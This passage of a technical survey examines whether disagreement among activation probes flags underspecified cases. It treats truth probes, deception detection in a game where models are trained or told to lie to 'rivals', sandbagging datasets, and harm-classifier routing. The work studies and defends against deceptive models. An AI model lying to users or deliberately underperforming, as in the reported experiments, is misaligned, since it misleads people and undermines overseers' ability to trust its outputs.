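But orthogonal probes can still agree. Suppose each of 20 activations is one point higher, on average, for true statements. Each activation alone is a usable probe, and the 20 probes are orthogonal, yet they may sort statements in much the same way. The difference between the average true statement and the average false one is a single direction with a component along each of the 20. Roger found something similar in real activations. Removing the difference-in-means direction reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance, while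 removing the direction that CCS had found had little effect.

In a reply to the post, one of the inventors of CCS asked how many of the 20 directions are functionally equivalent, meaning that they split statements into true and false in roughly the same way. That is the right question for a detector based on disagreement, and accuracy alone doesn't answer it. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of questions.

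### Features that are as consistent as knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too.

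They also proved that, for a version of the loss that treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. The change is to replace both probabilities by one minus their value on every question where the answer should differ. These proofs show that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find knowledge in particular, though they don't show that a linear probe can represent every set of answers or that training would find it. What a probe finds therefore depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point, that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

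Farquhar and colleagues then made other features of the prompts prominent. They trained CCS probes with 50 random seeds on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and compared them with two standard clustering methods. In their first test, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. All the methods fell to chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. The clustering methods mostly learned which word had been added, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

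Two further tests used an invented character called Alice, and they have opposite implications for a disagreement detector:

- Each film review came with the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The CCS probes consistently learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's.
- In a test on the topics of texts, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for company texts, while the rest gave the right one. On other texts, they did fairly well.

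An ensemble of the probes in the company test would split almost evenly on exactly the texts where the truth and Alice's answer differ. Farquhar and colleagues didn't use this split as a detector of underspecification, but it is the pattern one would want from such a detector. On the film reviews, a similar ensemble would mostly agree on the wrong feature.

They warn that the film probes may not represent Alice's opinion. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. They also worry, more broadly, that language models need to represent what many people believe in order to predict what those people write. The beliefs of a political group or a superstitious character are as consistent under negation as knowledge is, so adding more consistency rules might not exclude them.

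### The secret-bit game

Labels don't necessarily solve the problem, because two concepts can have the same labels throughout the training set. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings are redrawn on every trial so that a probe can't simply learn a letter.

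| Label for one pair of trials | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter (K means 1, L means 0) | K | L |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A "truth probe" trained only on these trials would therefore have the same training data and weights as a "prescribed-answer probe", and testing on more ally trials cannot show which name is correct.

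On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, and this fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.1 and 0.3 to two rival trials with a true bit of 1, and scores of 0.2 and 0.8 to two with a true bit of 0. As a truth probe, it should score the first two higher. Of the four possible comparisons, only 0.3 against 0.2 comes out that way, so its AUROC is 0.25. As a prescribed-answer probe, it should score the other two higher, which happens in the remaining three comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.75. Swapping the labels turns every right ranking into a wrong one and leaves ties at one half, so

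AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1.

An AUROC near zero for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer. It doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. All probes used the true bit as the label. In the table, the "reward-trained" models learned the game by reinforcement learning, while the "instructed" model was told in its system prompt to deceive rivals. The AUROCs are for predicting the true bit on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

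| Model | Rivals answered falsely | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama, 8 billion, reward-trained with changed settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma, 9 billion, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama, 8 billion, reward-trained | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

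The models in the last two rows gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so those answers were wrong about half the time. Their ally-only probes mostly tracked the truth, although the training labels were just as ambiguous as in the other rows. The labels fit both concepts, so which one a probe tracks depends on something about each model's activations.

Retraining the ally-only probes with new random seeds would have given no warning, because Jayabahu fitted them with regularised logistic regression, which has only one best solution. Comparing probes from different layers might have worked better. In the models whose final-layer probes ranked rival trials backwards, ally-only probes on earlier layers had reached an AUROC of 1.000 on those trials. A probe from each layer would have fitted the same ally trials perfectly but ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

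A second experiment produced this kind of conflict by changing only the prompt. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 15 differently worded orders to deceive rivals, trained one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, and kept that probe fixed. Jayabahu then trained a new probe on ally trials under each of the other 14 wordings. For one of these wordings, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the fixed probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.986 and the new probe had one of 0.080.

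The fixed probe looks better here, as its AUROC was at least 0.875 under every wording. But fixed probes can also fail. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe trained on that version reached 1.000.

These results have several limits. The main experiments use one game with single-letter answers. The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may read a retained copy of it rather than anything like a belief. The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal numbers. The mixed probe also needs rival trials with known bits, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

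The version in which the model has to calculate the bit partly answers the worry about copying. For example, the prompt might say how many items are in two queues and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with a calculated bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. The ally-only probe fell to 0.374 in a deep layer. But this model deceived rivals only about half the time, and three attempts to teach the calculated version with reinforcement learning failed. Also, the fact that a probe can read the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

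### Models fine-tuned to err

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues had already studied the ambiguity between truth and the model's answer, with a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models accepted a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output.

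In the middle layers, they mostly learned the correct answer and went on reporting it for Bob. In later layers, they sometimes followed the output instead, which fits Jayabahu's finding that ally-only probes reverse only in deeper layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose probe does almost as well as the best one on familiar data. They measured success as

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

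where the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of this gap. When it learned only from Alice's easiest questions and had to judge Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% in this harder test, and only 15% when it trained on all the data, although training without labels was supposed to be its advantage.

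Mallen and colleagues also built something close to a probe-disagreement detector. For each question, they listed the outputs of the probes on all the layers. They fitted a bell curve in many dimensions to these lists for Alice's easy questions, and then measured how far a new list x lay from its centre μ:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where the matrix Σ records how the outputs normally vary together. Suppose two layers' outputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are one point above average, the distance is 1.03. If one is a point above and the other a point below, it is 4.47, because layers that usually agree now disagree.

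This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95 for the best methods. It did worse on three datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that it responded to more than Bob's name. But the detector flags unusual patterns in general, so the distance also rises when all the layers agree on an extreme value. Two outputs that are both five points above average have a distance of 5.13, more than the conflicting pair.

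### When a probe contradicts the model's output

A probe can also disagree with the model itself. In 2023, some researchers took this as a sign that language models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two language models that were already old. They sorted the disagreements into three types:

- Confabulation: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
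- "Deception": the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues use the word because earlier studies did, and make no claim about intentions.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some kinds of question and the model's output on others.

Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the output was uncertain. "Deception" was common on only one of three datasets, CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. The probes did better than the outputs largely because they were better calibrated. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J, including the accuracy of a weighted average of the probe and output probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 other examples.

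| Dataset | Model's output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On SciQ, the average scored nearly two points higher than the probe, so the output contained information that the probe had missed. On CREAK, the output was barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would change the results. Researchers should check confidence before treating a disagreement as a conflict, because a probability of 0.55 from a probe and 0.45 from the model give opposite answers but nearly the same prediction.

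### How truth and deception probes generalise

Later studies mostly test whether a probe trained in one setting works in another, and their results vary widely. Jayabahu reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on other strategic deception, while Natarajan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing explains the low figure.

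Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined why transfer fails. They trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations in role-play scenarios and tested it on three other deception datasets. In two of them, a model reports on insider trading or answers a question about it. The third concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The AUROCs were 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606. Probes trained on the test settings reached between 0.87 and 0.95, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the test settings, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer.

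Directions that transferred better also fitted the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars searched the 100 directions for a small subset that transferred well. They used labels from the new setting to choose the subset, but trained the probe only on role-play examples. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred well.

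They then tried to find a good subset of directions without labels from the new setting. They had a language model describe what separated the role-play examples at the two ends of each direction and rate how well the contrast would generalise. The 19 highest-rated directions gave AUROCs of 0.881 on insider trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. The method helps most where the new setting is fairly similar to the training one, and the study covers one model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars didn't check where the original probe and the restricted one disagree, which would be a natural next step.

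More varied training data can also identify the intended direction. According to Jayabahu, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of truth and a feature that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two, just as adding rival trials does in the secret-bit game.

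### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two classes has to place every text somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a probability of 0.5 may mean that:

- the language model doesn't know;
- the probe has had too little training;
- the text has no truth value, such as a request to pass the salt;
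- the text is an unfinished statement, such as "Boston is in".

Two-class probes don't even give 0.5 reliably in these cases. One difference-in-means probe gave high scores to texts such as "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", which names places that don't exist.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a third class, "neither", alongside "true" and "false". A statement counts as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it a probability of at least ζ, a threshold above 0.5, as false if its negation reaches ζ, and as neither if both fall short. For example, if ζ is 0.8, a statement with probability 0.6 whose negation has probability 0.4 is neither. Their probe, sAwMIL, reads every token instead of only the last one and gives a separate probability for each class. It also uses conformal prediction, which sets its cut-offs on held-out labelled examples to keep its error rate below a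 chosen level.

"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" tests sAwMIL on 16 open models and reports a signal for "neither" distinct from those for true and false. Some disagreements between two-class probes probably come from forcing texts that are neither true nor false into one of the two classes, and a third class would remove them. But what a probe learns as "neither" depends on the training examples. A probe trained on invented place names might respond to unfamiliar words, and would then misjudge true statements about obscure towns. A third class also wouldn't help in the secret-bit game, where every trial has a definite truth value and the uncertainty is about what the labels mean.

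### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Truth probes may disagree on an input for three reasons, each with its own test: the labels may not fully specify the concept, the input may differ from the training data in a way unrelated to truth, or one of the probes may be weak.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak probe | Compare the probes on held-out data of the familiar kind | They disagree there too, and less after training on more of that data |
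| Shift in inputs | Change the format or wording but not the truth value | The disagreement appears or disappears |
| Unresolved label | Change only the feature that separates the candidate concepts | The probes switch between agreeing and disagreeing |

Roger's experiments include a clear case of a shift. Adding "That's right!" to the end of each text made CCS on GPT-J's last layer much less accurate, although the question and answer stayed the same. CCS probes eight layers earlier were less affected, so probes on the two layers would have disagreed more after the change. In Jayabahu's matched trials, the ally and rival versions differ by a single word, so they test for an unresolved label.

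The causes can also overlap. Rival trials are both a new kind of input and the cases that separate truth from the prescribed answer. To check the label itself, a developer can count how often the candidate labels differ in the training data. For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model answered falsely" agree, when both instructions are equally common and the deceptive one calls for a false answer:

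agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the share of false answers under that instruction. An instructed Llama model answered falsely in 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. At least 25 cases of disagreement would then take about 117 trials. At 99% agreement they would take 2,500, and at 100% no number of trials would be enough.

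None of these studies measured how well disagreement between truth probes detects underspecified cases. Mallen and colleagues' detector comes closest, but they scored it on telling Bob's prompts from Alice's. Their models would suit a direct test because Bob's answers are wrong on some questions and happen to be right on others. A researcher could train several probes on Alice's prompts, measure how much they disagree on each of Bob's prompts, and calculate the AUROC for picking out the questions Bob gets wrong.

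### Errors that probes share

Such a test might well give a low AUROC, because probes on one model share more sources of error than separate reward models do. The probes can use only what that model's activations contain. If the model has absorbed a popular misconception and represents it the same way it represents facts, every probe may classify it as true. The labels are another shared source of error. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that people label statements according to what humans know, while the model may never have learned some of those facts. All probes trained on these labels learn from the same mismatched examples.

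Changing the fitting method leaves more overlap between probes than one might expect. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a clustering method that ignores consistency, and in every case the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. The overlap also has a geometric reason. Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by Belrose that the difference-in-means direction has a positive inner product with every direction that a linear probe can use to tell the two classes apart. Useful linear probes therefore all point partly along the difference-in-means direction, even when they are orthogonal to one another.

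As with reward models' scores, no calculation on the probes' outputs can reveal an error they all share, but a few outside labels can. In the secret-bit game, any number of identical ally-only probes would agree about the rival trials. But if a developer knew the bits of just two rival trials, one 1 and one 0, a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 would rank them in the wrong order about 99% of the time.

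## Several probes for harm, and labels on which people disagree

In the secret-bit game, every trial had a right answer, so two correct labels could expose a reversed probe. Questions about harm often have no answer that everyone accepts. Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and for some comments that share is close to half. So when classifiers for harm disagree about an input, the training data may lack similar cases, or people may not agree on what counts as harmful. As with preferences between responses, more labels would resolve the disagreement only if the training data lacked similar cases.

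### One request, three answers

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) writes the judgment as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text of a request, I is the user's intent and C is the context, such as whether the user has permission. A probe has only the text, so it can't verify intent or context.

In an invented example, every harmful request in the training data has a dangerous topic, a hostile purpose and bad likely consequences, and no harmless request has any of these. Three probes fit the data perfectly, each using a different one of these features. A user then writes, "I look after the computers at a small clinic. Write a script that tries common passwords on every device, so I can find the weak ones."

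| What the probe learned | Invented score for harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.92 | Guessing passwords is a common method of attack |
| Intent | 0.15 | The stated purpose is to protect the clinic |
| Likely consequences | 0.55 | The script could find weak passwords, but also lock staff out of equipment |

The mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.31. A technician could say whether the script would lock the equipment, and the clinic could confirm that the user works there. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether to help people whose stories nobody can check, which is a question of policy.

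Schwarz tested whether real probes confuse topic with purpose. He fitted a difference-in-means probe for each of five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from public collections. He set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of other harmful requests from the same collection. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work.

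The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary requests and 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. The probes still scored the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But at the fixed thresholds, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

Schwarz also fitted three other kinds of classifier to the same activations and set their thresholds the same way. These flagged fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. They must therefore have disagreed with the difference-in-means probes on at least 27% of the harmful requests, although all the thresholds were meant to catch 95% of harmful requests of the familiar kind. Schwarz didn't test this disagreement as a warning sign, but a detector could have used it as one.

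When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original labels didn't determine which feature the probes should use. Schwarz labelled every pair himself using one written standard, so this ambiguity came from gaps in the data rather than disagreement about harm.

### Five probes for high-stakes conversations

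Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of probe on the same examples. One task was to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could have serious consequences. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,500 synthetic user messages per class.

Four of the five probes pair a fitting method, difference-in-means or logistic regression, with either the last token or an average over all tokens. The fifth, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio tested all five on held-out messages of the same kind and on 2,984 real multi-turn conversations labelled by GPT-4o.

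| Probe | AUROC, familiar messages | AUROC, new conversations | Caught at 1% false alarms, familiar | Caught at 1% false alarms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94.4% | 7.3% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.993 | 0.774 | 86.2% | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 0.686 | 68.4% | 5.5% |
| Difference-in-means, all tokens | 0.962 | 0.737 | 39.8% | 2.3% |
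| Difference-in-means, last token | 0.885 | 0.687 | 30.6% | 2.5% |

Every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and their ranking changed. Logistic regression on the last token fell from third to last, probably because the stakes of a long conversation can depend on any part of it.

A developer choosing by the familiar test would pick the attention probe. Its AUROC on the new conversations was only 0.019 below that of the best probe, a difference within the margin of error, and it still caught the most cases at a 1% false alarm rate. The test score was therefore a tolerable basis for choosing a probe, although it predicted very poorly how well that probe would work.

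Such large losses aren't inevitable. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which supplied the training messages, reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. According to Bajwa and Poesio, that paper's attention probe reached about 0.96 on these same conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that model size explains the gap. But they also report that the probe's average score fell only from 0.916 to 0.887 with an 8-billion-parameter model, so other differences, such as the smaller training set, probably matter too.

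We can tell little from these scores about how often the probes disagree. The two logistic regression probes with fixed token choices scored 0.774 and 0.686 on the new conversations, so they differed on somewhere between 9% and 54% of the pairs when ranking one high-stakes conversation against one low-stakes conversation. Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure the disagreement on each conversation.

### Contrast-consistent search on harmful statements

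Training probes without labels may not avoid the dispute about what counts as harmful. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied contrast-consistent search to matched safe and harmful statements in 16 language models. One pair is "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead".

They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, so the probe gives four scores per pair. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

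s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻.

If the probe accepts the safe statement and rejects the harmful one, with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in that order, the index is 0.18. If it accepts both, with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.82.

A second measure, polar consistency, compares the score for accepting the safe statement with the score for rejecting the harmful one, and the score for accepting the harmful statement with the score for rejecting the safe one. It is zero when both pairs match, even if all four scores are 0.5, so Sadiekh and colleagues use both measures. A probe that firmly prefers every harmful statement gets the same good results on both measures as one that firmly prefers every safe statement, so labels are needed to tell them apart.

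To study wording, they compared 625 pairs built with negation and a set of 622 pairs that also included freely reworded statements. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the average polar consistency differed by only 0.030 between the sets and the contradiction index by 0.073. When they replaced "not" in the negated pairs with the meaningless string "ttt", polar consistency changed by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322. The word "not" was about equally common in the safe and harmful statements, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting it.

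Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that their measures respond to meaning more than to surface form. But they analysed only models in which the probe reached 62.5% accuracy in at least one group of layers. On the two main sets, it reached that accuracy in about half of the larger models' layers and 19% of the smaller models' layers. The control also can't show that the probes track harm, because "ttt" would similarly disrupt a probe that tracks which claims most people reject, and harmful stereotypes are often such claims.

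The pairs also have clear labels, so they don't show what happens when people disagree about a label. Sadiekh and colleagues trained each probe ten times and averaged the results, which removed the variation between runs that a disagreement detector would need.

### Ensembles trained on divided labels

Some developers want an ensemble to reproduce the division among annotators. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, propose a method that can either encourage or discourage disagreement. They fine-tuned several BERT-type classifiers on labels from randomly chosen annotators, froze them, and then learned how many to use and how much weight wₖ to give each. Training minimises

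λ₁ L_F1 + λ₂ L_CE + λ₃ s L_Div + λ₄ L_Reg,

where the λs set the importance of each term. L_F1 penalises errors on the majority label, L_CE is the cross-entropy with the shares of annotators who gave each label, and L_Reg discourages large weights. The diversity term is

L_Div = average over texts of Σₖ,ₗ wₖwₗ ‖ŷₖ − ŷₗ‖₁,

where ŷₖ is member k's list of class probabilities and the double bars add up the absolute differences. The sign s is +1 to penalise disagreement and −1 to reward it.

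Suppose two members give "offensive" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. They differ by 0.6 on "offensive" and by 0.6 on "not offensive", so the distance between them is 1.2. With equal weights, L_Div is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.22. Because the members are frozen, L_Div can only change how the ensemble combines them. Unlike DivDis, it can't make a member learn a new concept.

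The next table gives the cross-entropy on test texts for a version of the method that scores every member separately. Lower values mean a closer match to the annotators.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Ratio of common to rare label | Rewarding disagreement | Penalising disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny in Arabic posts | 3 | 1.4 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| Abuse in dialogues | 2 to 7 | 5.2 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
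| Hate speech about Brexit | 6 | 9.9 | 0.460 | 0.349 |
| Offensive posts on several topics | 5 | 2.4 | 0.524 | 0.528 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the best sign depends on why the annotators disagree. Keeping disagreement helps when it reflects different interpretations, and suppressing it helps when it comes from something like a very rare label. The table is roughly consistent with this, but the sign's effect also depends on the loss. When the cross-entropy instead scored one randomly drawn member at a time, rewarding disagreement was better on the Brexit data, at 0.347 against 0.449, even though the annotators were the same. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a real difference of opinion from an artefact of the data, so a developer has to choose the sign by testing both.

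They also tried training each member on one annotator's labels. This matched the annotators' shares more closely on the dialogues and the Brexit posts, where a few people had each labelled many texts, but less closely on the offensive posts, where the labelling was divided among 670 people. When each member represents a person, disagreement between members predicts disagreement between people, which is different from uncertainty about one intended concept.

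### Predicting where people disagree

Other systems try to find contested texts by asking one language model several questions. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text could identify the quarter of 142,658 Civil Comments on which raters disagreed most. Yadav asked the model whether each comment was toxic, along with six narrower questions, such as whether it was a threat and whether it was an insult.

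The model's uncertainty about the main question had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than chance, while the average entropy of its six narrower answers had an AUROC of 0.750. Yadav calls this average a "spread", but, like the average entropy of an ensemble's members, it measures how uncertain each answer is rather than how much the answers differ.

The advantage was also smaller on the 435 comments that Yadav used to compare several systems, where the AUROCs were 0.562 and 0.607. For Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity classifier, uncertainty about the main question worked better than the narrower questions.

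Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, measured real disagreement between answers. They gave one language model five sets of instructions, each stressing a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each resulting moderator decided whether to keep or remove 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset and explained its decisions. The table shows how well different signals identified the quarter of posts on which human annotators disagreed most.

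| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One moderator's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one moderator | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the five moderators' votes | 0.66 |
| Votes combined with similarity of the explanations | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement | 0.73 |

Using five moderators instead of running one repeatedly added only 0.02. Comparing their explanations helped more. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that similar explanations with different conclusions may indicate a conflict of values, while different explanations may indicate missing context. But they warn that nobody can identify the cause from the models' outputs alone. For example, two moderators might both mention free speech and harm but decide differently because their instructions weighted those concerns differently.

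### Sending uncertain requests to a larger classifier

A probe costs so little to run that a developer can check every request with it and use a language model only for doubtful cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe this approach for requests for help with cyberattacks. It uses one probe and two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, treat the request as harmless;
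- if it is at or above the upper threshold, treat it as an attack;
- if it is between them, ask a language model to decide.

The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with each used alone. In the weighted error, false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
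| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Using the probe and sending about 8% of requests on to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, presumably because the two make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That combination probably sends fewer requests to Flash, since sending 8% of equally long requests would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. Google has deployed misuse probes based on this work in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't say whether the deployed system uses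 these thresholds.

The routing rule responds to one probe's uncertainty, which can differ from disagreement among several probes. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the topic probe would classify the invented clinic request as an attack, the intent probe would classify it as harmless, and the consequences probe would refer it to the language model. A developer who had only the topic probe would see a confident score and no reason to look further. Conversely, if all three probes gave 0.5, each would refer the request even though they agreed.

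Kramár and colleagues could have measured disagreement, because they trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds. They kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, but another seed was often much better on the test data, which came from different sources. So validation didn't separate seeds that behaved differently on new inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues would expect from an underspecified pipeline. But Kramár and colleagues used the seeds only to find a better probe, and didn't check whether the 100 scores spread out on the requests that the chosen probe got wrong.

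The best signal for referring a case to human review also depends on the purpose of the referral. Yadav assigns a cost to each action. If p is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, leaving it up costs C₁p, removing it costs C₂(1 − p), and human review has a fixed cost. Suppose C₁ is 5, C₂ is 1 and a review costs 0.7. Review then has the lowest cost when p is between 0.14 and 0.30. When raters split evenly, removing the comment costs only 0.5, so removal without review has the lowest cost even though disagreement is at its highest. In Yadav's experiment, the model's uncertainty about the main question was the better signal for reducing cost, although it was useless for finding contested comments.

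### The missing comparison

The evidence that disagreement among harm probes can serve as a warning is mostly indirect. Schwarz's results imply that probes fitted to the same requests can give conflicting decisions where the labels don't separate topic from purpose. Wawer and Chudziak found that disagreement predicts human disagreement moderately well, but they studied prompted moderators rather than probes. Neither result shows that several probes would identify doubtful cases better than one good probe with two thresholds.

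A direct test would train several probes on the same labels and compare three methods of choosing which inputs to refer, with the same number of referrals for each. The first would refer the inputs on which the probes' scores vary most. The second would refer those on which the best single probe's score is closest to its threshold. The third should refer those on which the probes' average score is closest to the threshold, because averaging alone might explain any improvement over the single probe.

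The test would also need two kinds of difficult input: Schwarz's matched requests, which have settled labels but are missing from ordinary training data, and contested comments, each labeled by many raters who disagree. If the spread rose equally on both, a developer could use it to find cases that needed attention, but not to decide whether to collect more examples or write a clearer policy.
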